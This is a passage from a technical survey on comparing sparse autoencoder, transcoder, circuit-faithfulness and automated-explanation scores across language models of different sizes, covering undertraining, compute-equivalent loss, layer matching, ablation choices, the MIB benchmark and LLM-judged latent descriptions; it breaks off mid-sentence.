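Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE with $n$ latents needs to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so an SAE with eight times as many latents needs 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens. They trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, but ran out of compute before it converged, so its scores probably understate what an SAE of that width can do.

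Koriagin and colleagues measured the effect directly on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active latents on average. The table gives the best explained variance at each width and budget.

| Latents | 128M tokens | 640M tokens | 1.28B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

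Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raises the score by 0.034 at the smallest token budget and by 0.067 at the largest. A team that trained every SAE on 128 million tokens would wrongly conclude that width hardly matters beyond 32,000 latents. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing models, because researchers usually train wider SAEs on larger models. If the token budget stays the same, those wider SAEs are further from convergence.

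The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted separates the two shortfalls:

$$\text{explained variance} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N^{-0.477}.$$

The constants match the reported results if $D$ is the width in thousands and $N$ is the number of effective training tokens in millions. With 32,000 latents, the penalty for limited width is 0.061 at any training budget. The penalty for limited training is 0.043 with 128 million fresh tokens and 0.014 with 1.28 billion. These constants apply to one layer of one model at one sparsity, so the formula can't correct scores from other layers, models or sparsities, but it shows that the penalty for undertraining can be nearly as large as the penalty for a narrow dictionary.

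The tokens are "effective" because repeated activations count for less than new ones. At the largest budget, repeating 20 million distinct activations worked about as well as collecting new ones for 16,000 latents, while 128,000 latents needed 160 million. Two SAEs trained for the same number of steps can therefore differ in how many effective tokens they trained on. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million distinct activations, repeated about 16 times. That may be enough for 2,048 latents, but it is less than the 8 million that Koriagin and colleagues needed for 16,000 latents at a similar budget.

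The most direct check is to train the SAEs on both models for several times longer and see whether the gap between them changes.

### Compute-equivalent loss

Delta loss has the same unit in every model, but an increase of 0.1 is more serious in some models than in others. Gao and colleagues propose converting the spliced model's loss into the amount of pretraining compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. With the 16-million-latent SAE spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss measured against zero ablation. The 10% figure is far more informative about how much predictive ability the reconstruction has destroyed.

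The conversion needs a law that relates loss to compute. As an illustration, suppose loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, so that $L = a\,C^{-0.05}$. If splicing raises the loss from $L$ to $L + \Delta$, the share of effective compute that remains is

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L}{L+\Delta}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{L}{L+\Delta}\right)^{20}.$$

A delta loss of 0.1 is equivalent to keeping $(2.0/2.1)^{20} \approx 38\%$ of the compute for a model with a loss of 2.0, and $(3.0/3.1)^{20} \approx 52\%$ for a model with a loss of 3.0. The better model loses a larger share of its compute because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Under this law, GPT-4's 10% would correspond to a loss about 12% higher than normal.

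The result depends heavily on the scaling law. With an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the model with a loss of 2.0 keeps 30% of its compute, and with 0.06 it keeps 44%. Many scaling laws also include a floor, a minimum loss that more compute cannot reduce. If the floor is 1.5 and the rest of the loss falls with an exponent of 0.15, the two models keep about 30% and 65% of their compute, so the gap between them more than doubles.

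Fitting such a law requires a family of smaller models with the same training recipe, tokenizer and test text, so nobody can compute the score from an SAE and its own model alone. This is less of a problem for large models, because many families already include small ones and training a few more takes little compute by comparison. On The Pile, for example, the loss of Pythia 410M is roughly 0.3 higher than that of Pythia 2.8B. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so a delta loss of 0.3 would make the larger one equivalent to a model trained with about 15% of its compute. The problem is more serious for the smallest model in a family. GPT-2 small, for example, has no smaller released GPT-2 model to compare it with when an SAE raises its loss.

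Compute-equivalent loss is also a poor way to compare sites, for the same reason as delta loss. Under the illustrative law with an exponent of 0.05, an SAE that always output zeros for the attention output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B would keep 90% of the compute, while the best residual-stream SAE at that layer in the Gated SAE paper would keep 75%. One could rescale the score against ablation, but its zero point would then differ between sites, as it does for loss recovered.

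I know of no commonly used loss score that handles differences in baseline loss better than this one when comparing models of different sizes at one site. Papers should report it with the original loss and delta loss, so that readers can redo the conversion with another scaling law. The score describes only average performance, so a spliced GPT-4 with the same loss as a much smaller model may still make quite different mistakes.

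### A research log on Pythia

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, one researcher's log from February 2026, reports a case where reconstruction and loss scores move in opposite directions as the model grows. The researcher trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M at three depths, with six settings of $k$ from 8 to 256. Each of the 36 SAEs had 32 latents per dimension and trained on 10 million tokens. The test set was 200 sequences of 256 tokens.

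The log's loss score, called preserved performance below, is

$$\text{preserved performance} = 2 - \frac{\text{loss with the reconstruction}}{\text{original loss}}.$$

A score of 1 means no harm and 0 means that the loss doubled. These are the results at mid-depth with 8 active latents:

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Preserved performance | 0.340 | 0.235 |
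| 95% interval for preserved performance | 0.169 to 0.469 | 0.050 to 0.382 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Relative error norm | 0.509 | 0.576 |

Splicing in the reconstruction raises loss by 76.5% in the larger model and 66% in the smaller one, even though the larger model's reconstruction looks nearly complete by explained variance.

This is possible because the squared error is 3.7 times as large in the 410M model but the variance is 18 times as large, so the unexplained share falls from 19.3% to 3.9%. The researcher calculated the variance totals from the explained variance, so they are not separate evidence. The participation ratio was measured separately, and it suggests that one direction dominates in the large model. It was 3.96 at layer 3 of the small model and 1.18 at layer 12 of the large one. These values imply that the largest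 direction holds at most 50% of the variance in the small model and at least 85% in the large one. If both SAEs reconstructed that direction perfectly, they would miss 26–39% of the remaining variance in the small model and 26–50% in the large one. The larger model's apparent advantage could then disappear.

This may also explain why explained variance rises with model size in the log and falls in the Qwen3 results. Koriagin and colleagues rescale activations to length 1 before training, which stops a few very large activations from dominating the total. The model families and budgets also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

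At mid-depth, the 410M model had the higher explained variance and the lower preserved performance at every setting of $k$, although the gap in preserved performance shrank from 0.106 at $k = 8$ to between 0.017 and 0.037 at $k = 32$ and above. A second set of mid-depth runs added Pythia-160M. At $k = 8$, preserved performance was 0.372, 0.331 and 0.269 from the smallest model to the largest. It also fell with size at $k = 16$, but not at $k = 32$ or $k = 64$, where the 160M model scored lowest.

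The log also includes estimates of how many active latents each model needs. To reach a preserved performance of 0.90 at mid-depth, the 70M model needed about 117 and the 410M model about 188. Someone would therefore have to read 60% more latents for the larger model, but these are a smaller share of its available dimensions (18%, compared with 23% for the 70M model).

These results have considerable limits, which the researcher acknowledges. Each setting has one training seed. The intervals in the table overlap, and if the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.105 would be only about 0.9 standard errors. The matching signs across six settings are weaker evidence than they seem, because all six comparisons use the same two models.

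The loss score is nonstandard. It divides by each model's original loss, which favours models that predict badly to begin with. A delta loss of 0.3 gives a score of 0.90 if the original loss is 3.0, but 0.85 if it is 2.0. The original losses aren't in the log. If the 70M model's original loss is more than 16% above the 410M model's, the smaller model has the larger delta loss at $k = 8$, so the ranking depends on which score is used.

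Undertraining is the most serious problem. Ten million tokens is less than a tenth of the smallest budget that Koriagin and colleagues tried, and the SAE on the 410M model had twice as many latents to train with it. Only 12–15% of latents ever fired on the test text in the second set of runs at $k = 8$. The researcher later retrained both mid-depth SAEs at $k = 32$ with ten times the data:

| Model, $k = 32$ | Preserved performance, 10M tokens | Preserved performance, 100M tokens | Latents that fire, 10M tokens | Latents that fire, 100M tokens |
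|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.731 | 0.898 | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.714 | 0.920 | 50.1% | 94.1% |

The larger model scored better with more training, but this doesn't settle the result at $k = 8$, where the original gap was widest. At that setting, the researcher retrained only the 70M SAE, on 50 million tokens, and its preserved performance rose from 0.340 to 0.670. That gain is three times the original difference between the models, so until someone also retrains the 410M SAE, the log is weak evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct faithfully. It is much stronger evidence that explained variance can rise with model size without the reconstruction preserving more of the model's performance.

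### Matching layers by depth

A comparison between models also needs a rule for choosing layers, since layer 12 is the middle of Pythia-410M and doesn't exist in Pythia-70M. The usual rule is to match relative depth. For the most detailed part of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues chose layers about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, counting from zero:

| Gemma 3 model | 25% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
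|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1B | 7 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 4B | 9 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| 12B | 12 | 24 | 31 | 41 |
| 27B | 16 | 31 | 40 | 53 |

At these layers, every model has residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150, which makes the release unusually convenient for studying model size. But equal widths don't make the task equally difficult, because the narrowest dictionary has about 26 latents per dimension in the 270M model and only 3 in the 27B model.

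There is good evidence that relative depth is a sensible starting point for matching layers between models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fits linear maps between the layers of two models with different layer counts and finds that layers at the same relative position correspond best. The paper concludes that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

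Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, reached a similar but less tidy result with 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at each layer, then measured agreement between two layers by how many of these texts appeared in both sets of ten. For every pair of models, agreement was higher on average between layers at corresponding depths than between other layers.

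The correspondence isn't strictly proportional, however. In one of their examples, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agree on seven of the ten neighbours of a text, although these layers are about 31% and 48% of the way through their models. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, to Mistral 7B, with 32, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the smaller model compressed the middle ones into fewer layers. They suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, but that the more abstract work in the middle can take more or fewer. If so, matching layers at 25% depth is riskier than matching them at 50% or 65%. The 25% point is layer 20 in the 70B model and layer 8 in Mistral 7B, but Mistral's layer 8 may correspond more closely to layer 8 of the larger model.

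Even similar neighbouring layers can distribute their variance very differently. In the Pythia log, the participation ratio of the 410M model falls from 112 at layer 4 to 2 at layer 5. The log's early comparison uses layer 4, and explained variance would have meant something quite different at layer 5, only 4% of the model's depth away. It is safer to compare whole curves over depth, or at least to check a few neighbouring layers and report how their variance is distributed.

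The last layer needs separate treatment. Its residual stream goes straight to the final normalisation and the output matrix, so it has to hold the next-token prediction in a form the output matrix can decode. At 85% of the way through a large model, several blocks can still change the stream. A very small model may have no layer that is both this late and followed by several blocks. Pythia-70M has only six blocks, so each one covers 17% of its depth. The log's late comparison therefore compares its final block with layer 20 of Pythia-410M, which has three more blocks after it.

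Gao and colleagues found that normalised error in GPT-2 small generally rose with depth and then fell in the last two layers, but splicing in reconstructions at those two layers harmed the model's predictions more than at any earlier layer. Early SAEs on the last layer were also qualitatively worse than those on layer 8. Comparisons between small and large models should therefore match final layer to final layer, and leave the final layer out when matching the layers in between.

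## Scores for transcoders and circuits

An SAE on an MLP output receives that output and rewrites it. A transcoder receives the MLP's input and has to predict the output without seeing it. If $y = \text{MLP}(x)$, and $E$ and $D$ are a tool's encoder and decoder, the two squared errors are

$$\text{SAE: } \lVert y - D(E(y)) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{transcoder: } \lVert y - D(E(x)) \rVert^2.$$

Dividing the squared errors of an SAE and a transcoder by the variance of $y$ gives two FVUs with the same zero point and unit, but they measure performance on different tasks. Suppose the MLP computes $|x|$ for a single number $x$. An SAE can copy the result with one latent, while a transcoder needs one latent for positive $x$ and another for negative $x$. A transcoder may therefore perform its task better than an SAE performs its own, even if the transcoder has a higher FVU.

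Delta loss is easier to compare, because the SAE and the transcoder both replace the same vector, the MLP's output. But the real MLP still runs when an SAE is in place, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP itself, so the same delta loss is harder for a transcoder to reach.

### Transcoders, skip transcoders and SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both tools on the MLPs of the same models, with TopK activations and 8 billion tokens each. They also introduced TopK *skip transcoders*, which add a linear map from input to output:

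$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The detection score in the table is the percentage of texts on which a language model, given a description of a latent, correctly judges whether the latent fires. Each cell lists the values for the SAE, the plain transcoder and the skip transcoder, in that order.

| Model | Active latents | Detection score (%) | Rise in loss (%) |
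|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders have more explainable latents than SAEs and do less harm in every row. Plain transcoders are also more explainable but do more harm than SAEs. The loss of plain transcoders gets worse when the number of active latents doubles, which suggests noise or a training problem.

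Lieberum and colleagues also found that, in Gemma 2 2B, plain transcoders raise the loss more than MLP-output SAEs at the same L0. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including Gemma's gated MLPs, a JumpReLU function that helps SAEs more than transcoders, and implementation errors. The Pythia results make the first two less likely to be the full explanation, because Pythia's MLPs have no gates and Paulo and colleagues used TopK.

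The comparison at equal L0 favours skip transcoders because L0 doesn't count the skip connection. In Gemma 2 2B, a skip transcoder with 32 active latents also has a dense matrix that can use all 2,304 dimensions on every token. To separate the two contributions, one would have to score the best linear map without latents, which Paulo and colleagues leave to future work.

Their Gemma SAEs also look weak, explaining only 17–22% of the variance at four layers, compared with 67–82% for skip transcoders. The SAE that Gupte and colleagues trained on an MLP output in a pruned version of the same model explained 75%. The Pythia-160M baseline is more believable. From layer 2 to layer 10, SAEs explain 76–88% of the variance, and plain transcoders explain only 2 to 3 percentage points less, although they predict the output without receiving it as input.

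Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's skip connection turns it into a transcoder for the residual stream. This would change its explained variance without changing its errors. Suppose the original transcoder fails to explain 30% of the variance in the MLP output, and that output has 1% of the variance of the residual stream. The converted transcoder fails to explain only 0.3% of the stream's variance, so its explained variance rises from 70% to 99.7%.

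### Latents that write to many layers

A *cross-layer transcoder* has latents at every layer, and each one can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such tools on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latents at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

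$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The training loss for a cross-layer transcoder sums the squared errors over all layers and adds a penalty for active latents. An active latent counts once towards L0, however many layers it writes to. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, all of which the cross-layer transcoder represented with latents at layer 1. It therefore gets a lower L0 for the same content, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that its causal structure may differ from the model's. If the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other from layer to layer in the model, the shorter version omits this.

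A cross-layer transcoder's L0 also counts active latents across the whole model. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model has an L0 of 88, or about 5 for each of the 17 layers with an MLP. But the last layer's prediction can use all 88 active latents, and if every layer has the same number of them, the average prediction can use about 47. None of these figures is equivalent to the L0 of a single-layer transcoder. The same problem affects Gemma Scope 2, which has single-layer transcoders with target L0 values of 10 and 100 and cross-layer ones with targets of 50 and 150. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a full set of single-layer transcoders with an L0 of 10 has 260 active latents per token and is less sparse than the cross-layer transcoder with a target of 150.

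Reconstruction error is also an average over layers. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 30 million latents and an L0 of 235. Haiku's transcoder had more latents, more active latents and about five times as much training data, yet its error was nearly twice as high. This is fair evidence that Haiku's MLPs are harder to predict, although the two transcoders were trained on different kinds of text. An average can also hide large differences between layers, like those Zhuo and colleagues found in Qwen3 8B.

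McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lower FVU at a given L0 in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They also traced how latents influenced the next token on one prompt in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, and counted the latents needed to account for a given share of that influence. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones, and skip connections reduced the number further for both. Part of the reduction from skip connections may come from the counting method, because influence that passes through a skip connection adds no latents to the count.

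### Circuit faithfulness

To test whether a circuit carries out a behaviour, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The usual measure $m$ is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct token minus its score for a wrong one. If $N$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated, then

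$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered, and it has no upper limit. Suppose three components add 3, 1 and −1 to the logit difference, which is 0 when all three are ablated. The full model has a logit difference of 3. A circuit with the first two components has a logit difference of 4, so its faithfulness is 133%. A circuit with only the first has a faithfulness of 100%, even though it leaves out two components that affect the logit difference.

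Published scores vary much more than this. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 348% for a circuit in Pythia-70M, and 7% and 23% for two circuits in a Gemma model. Including more latents moved the scores towards 100%, though not steadily. For Pythia, the paper also counts the token embeddings and all latents in layer 0 as part of the circuit, whether or not they had a large effect. Scores aren't directly comparable between papers that automatically include different layers.

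*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes an older definition that avoids the ratio and only requires the absolute difference between $m(C)$ and $m(N)$ to be small. This keeps the score in logits, but a gap of 0.5 is much more serious when the full model's logit difference is 1 than when it is 5.

The choice of $m$ also matters. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly of early-layer components, can reproduce the most probable part of a model's predictions. A circuit may therefore look complete on a measure that uses only a few likely tokens but fail to reproduce much of the full distribution.

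### How much the ablation method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested published circuits with different ablation methods. A researcher has to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, and at which tokens. The researcher can also start from a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit, instead of starting from a normal prompt and ablating the rest. No two of the seven earlier studies that the paper reviewed used the same combination of choices.

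Their main case is a circuit in GPT-2 small for *indirect object identification*. The model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone. It should continue with "Mary". The original study replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages and found a faithfulness of 87%. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0% for the same circuit.

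Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Ablating at every token gave lower scores than ablating only where the circuit's description allowed. Replacing activations with those from another prompt also gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating connections at specific tokens, the method that best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

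Scores also varied between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. As with FVU, the order of averaging therefore matters. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, while averaging the two ratios gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

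The ablation method can also change the score of a model whose components have all been ablated. When Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport from three options, replacing all component activations with their averages gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0%, because those activations lead the model to the wrong answer.

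The best evidence that different ablation methods can each be right comes from a tiny transformer studied by Miller and colleagues, whose workings were known because its weights were compiled from a program. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt keeps the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the reference circuit perfectly once it was defined with the same kind of ablation they used.

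Results also depend on whether a test removes components or restores them. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing one has no effect, but restoring one to a corrupted run brings the answer back. If both are necessary, removing one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines both kinds of test to separate these cases, and adds a score for whether the two kinds are on the same scale.

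Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. They recommend describing the method precisely, ablating connections when testing circuits made of connections, and reporting the worst cases along with the average. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same ablation method.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

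*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes most of these choices. It pairs each prompt with a predetermined altered version, takes all replacement activations from that version, and uses the logit difference throughout. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task.

The benchmark tests each circuit-finding method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Outperforming the full model therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. The table compares random circuits with those found by one of the best methods, which estimates each connection's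 effect from gradients.

| Task and model | CPR, random | CPR, best-known method | CMD, random | CMD, best-known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Gemma 2 2B | 0.30 | 3.20 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 2.08 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

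Random circuits get almost the same scores in all the models, mostly because of how the benchmark computes the area. If a random half of the connections recovers nothing and the full model recovers everything, a straight line between these points gives an area of exactly 0.25. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the models share a common zero point.

The same calculation gives small circuits very little weight. One method might reach full faithfulness with 0.1% of the connections, while another has zero faithfulness at 2% and full faithfulness at 5%. Their CMD scores would differ by only about 0.035, although the second method needs 50 times as many connections to reach full faithfulness.

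CPR is hard to compare between models. The 3.20 for Gemma doesn't show that the method works better there than in GPT-2 small. It may only mean that components outside the circuit work against the correct answer more strongly in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have different scales, so their leaderboard passes each one through a sigmoid before averaging:

$$\text{sigmoid}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

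The sigmoid turns scores of 0.25, 0.98 and 3.20 into 0.56, 0.73 and 0.96. This stops one very high score from dominating the average, but the same curve is used for every model and task, so it can't correct for differences between their scales. CMD is easier to compare across models because 0 means a perfect match at every model size. But a CMD of 0.1 is still a fraction of a logit difference, and that difference varies with the model and the task.

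To compare circuits made of different parts, the benchmark measures their size in connections. A component counts as all of its outgoing connections, and one coordinate of a component with $d$ coordinates counts as $1/d$ of them. Suppose a component has 100 outgoing connections and only 5 matter. A method that selects connections can include just those 5, but one that selects components has to count all 100. Mueller and colleagues think this is why methods that select components usually do badly. The ranking of methods also depends on which score is used. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a method that selects coordinates has the highest CPR, at 1.87 against 1.05 for the method in the table, but a worse CMD, at 0.33 against 0.14.

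The benchmark is therefore most useful for comparing methods on one model and task, which is what Mueller and colleagues designed the two scores for. Averages across tasks are less reliable, partly because some methods were too slow or needed too much memory to run on the larger models. Checking whether a method finds the right connections requires a known answer, so the benchmark also includes a small transformer trained to contain a specific circuit. Testing the exact effect of each connection gave the best CMD of any method for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but in the transformer with the known circuit it identified the correct connections less well than random scores did.

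A second track tests whether a tool can locate a concept within an activation. It swaps in the concept's value from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, swapping the answer token's value through Gemma Scope latents worked 70% of the time on average across layers and 89% at the best layer. Swapping it through the activation's own coordinates worked 82% of the time on average and 99% at the best layer. The percentages mean the same thing at every layer, but, as with the Qwen toxicity detector, a low percentage at an early layer isn't evidence of a poor SAE.

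### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time by drawing an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors. Each *error node* contains the difference between a real MLP output and its reconstruction. Adding these differences back makes the graph reproduce the model's output exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't raise the loss. The error appears as unexplained influence, because error nodes have no inputs.

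To measure influence, they take the absolute strength of every connection and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens and not at error nodes. The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. If $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s direct input that comes from errors, and $w_t$ is the node's influence on the output, then

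$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Suppose a graph is a single chain from an input token to the output, and every node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error. Completeness is 0.80 for a chain of any length, but the replacement score falls with length, from $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ for three steps to $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$ for six.

Ameisen and colleagues report a difference in replacement score between two tools, and path length probably explains most of it. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two tools leave about the same share of each step unexplained, but the cross-layer transcoder has fewer steps. In a simple chain, these scores would imply about 2.2 steps for the cross-layer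 transcoder and 4.0 for the single-layer ones. The average path lengths on a different prompt were similar, at 2.3 and 3.7.

Both scores count errors only as far as they influence the output, which is an advantage over FVU. But the graphs keep the attention pattern fixed, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, and neither score covers this. The scores also use absolute values, so two errors with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling.

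Comparisons should use full graphs, because every node that a researcher removes to simplify a graph counts as an error. On one prompt, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, and keeping 27 gave 0.58.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the graph describes the model's real mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the model and its replacement model in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew over later layers. Without the error nodes and the fixed attention pattern, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The original had predicted these prompts correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure can't be compared with a score on ordinary text.

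Ameisen and colleagues use the replacement and completeness scores to compare kinds and sizes of transcoder, but they do not publish a comparison between models. Such a comparison is now practical because PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page describes an open tool that builds the same kind of graph for any model with trained transcoders. The comparison would need to use the same prompts for every model. It would also need to report the average path length with each replacement score, since a deeper model could score worse just because its computations take more steps.

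## Explanation scores and benchmarks

Reconstruction, loss and sparsity scores don't measure whether a person could understand an SAE's latents. An SAE has too many latents to read by hand, so researchers use automated explanation scores, which rely on a language model to interpret them. Benchmarks add tests with labelled concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Both kinds of score are usually plain accuracies, but equal accuracies may not mean equal quality, because 0.80 can be hard to reach at one layer and almost guaranteed at another.

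### How a language model grades a latent

SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, scores explanations in four steps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judging model:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model in sequences of 128 tokens, and pick 1,000 latents at random from those that fire.
2. For each latent, collect the sequences on which it fires most strongly and some on which it fires less, mark the tokens where it fires, and ask the judging model for a short description.
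3. Put together a test of 14 sequences. Two have the latent's strongest activations, two come from a draw that favours strong activations, and ten are random.
4. Give the judging model the description and the unmarked sequences, and ask which ones activate the latent. The score is the share of correct answers.

If the latent fires in none of the random sequences, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. Chanin found that an SAE with random weights scored 0.694, while a real SAE with the same L0 scored 0.790. Useful scores on this test therefore start at about 0.7. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 50 activating and 50 non-activating sequences per latent, so guessing gives 50%, and a score of 0.80 is a much better result there than on the first test.

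*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests that Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Detection*, which the skip-transcoder experiments also used, works much like SAEBench's test. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on them. Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the judge rates a random positive example above a random negative one. A judge that guesses would score 0.5 on average.

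All these tests evaluate only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents, so that almost every latent wrote the wrong vector, the explanation score stayed at 0.790.

### What changes the score besides the SAE

How often a latent fires affects what the random sequences contain. With an L0 of 50 and 16,384 latents, the average latent would fire at least once in 32% of random 128-token sequences if it fired independently on each token. With 65,536 latents and the same L0, it would fire in 9%. Unless the benchmark filters out these sequences, the judge has to spot far more weak, incidental activations for the narrower SAE than for the wider one.

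Real latents fire in clusters, so the effect is probably smaller than this, but published results show an effect in the same direction. McDougall and colleagues found rarer latents slightly easier to explain. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores rise with width and are often higher at low L0. Chanin tested two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the one with 65,000 latents scored 0.839 while the one with 16,000 scored 0.820.

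An explanation's score also depends on the contrasting text. Heap and colleagues list a latent from layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B whose description is about economic concepts, development and business. In its top examples, the latent fires on "Development" and "Authority". Random web text is seldom about economic development, so this description would score well against random sequences even though it is too broad. Business articles without those words would be a harder test.

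The judging model adds some noise. When Chanin retested the same 1,000 latents with different seeds, the standard deviation on one SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002, so roughly three quarters of the variance came from which latents the benchmark sampled. Repeated runs can't reveal a bias that the judge has every time, such as describing single words better than abstract topics.

Such a bias would affect layers differently, because early latents are often tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues measure this with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, then

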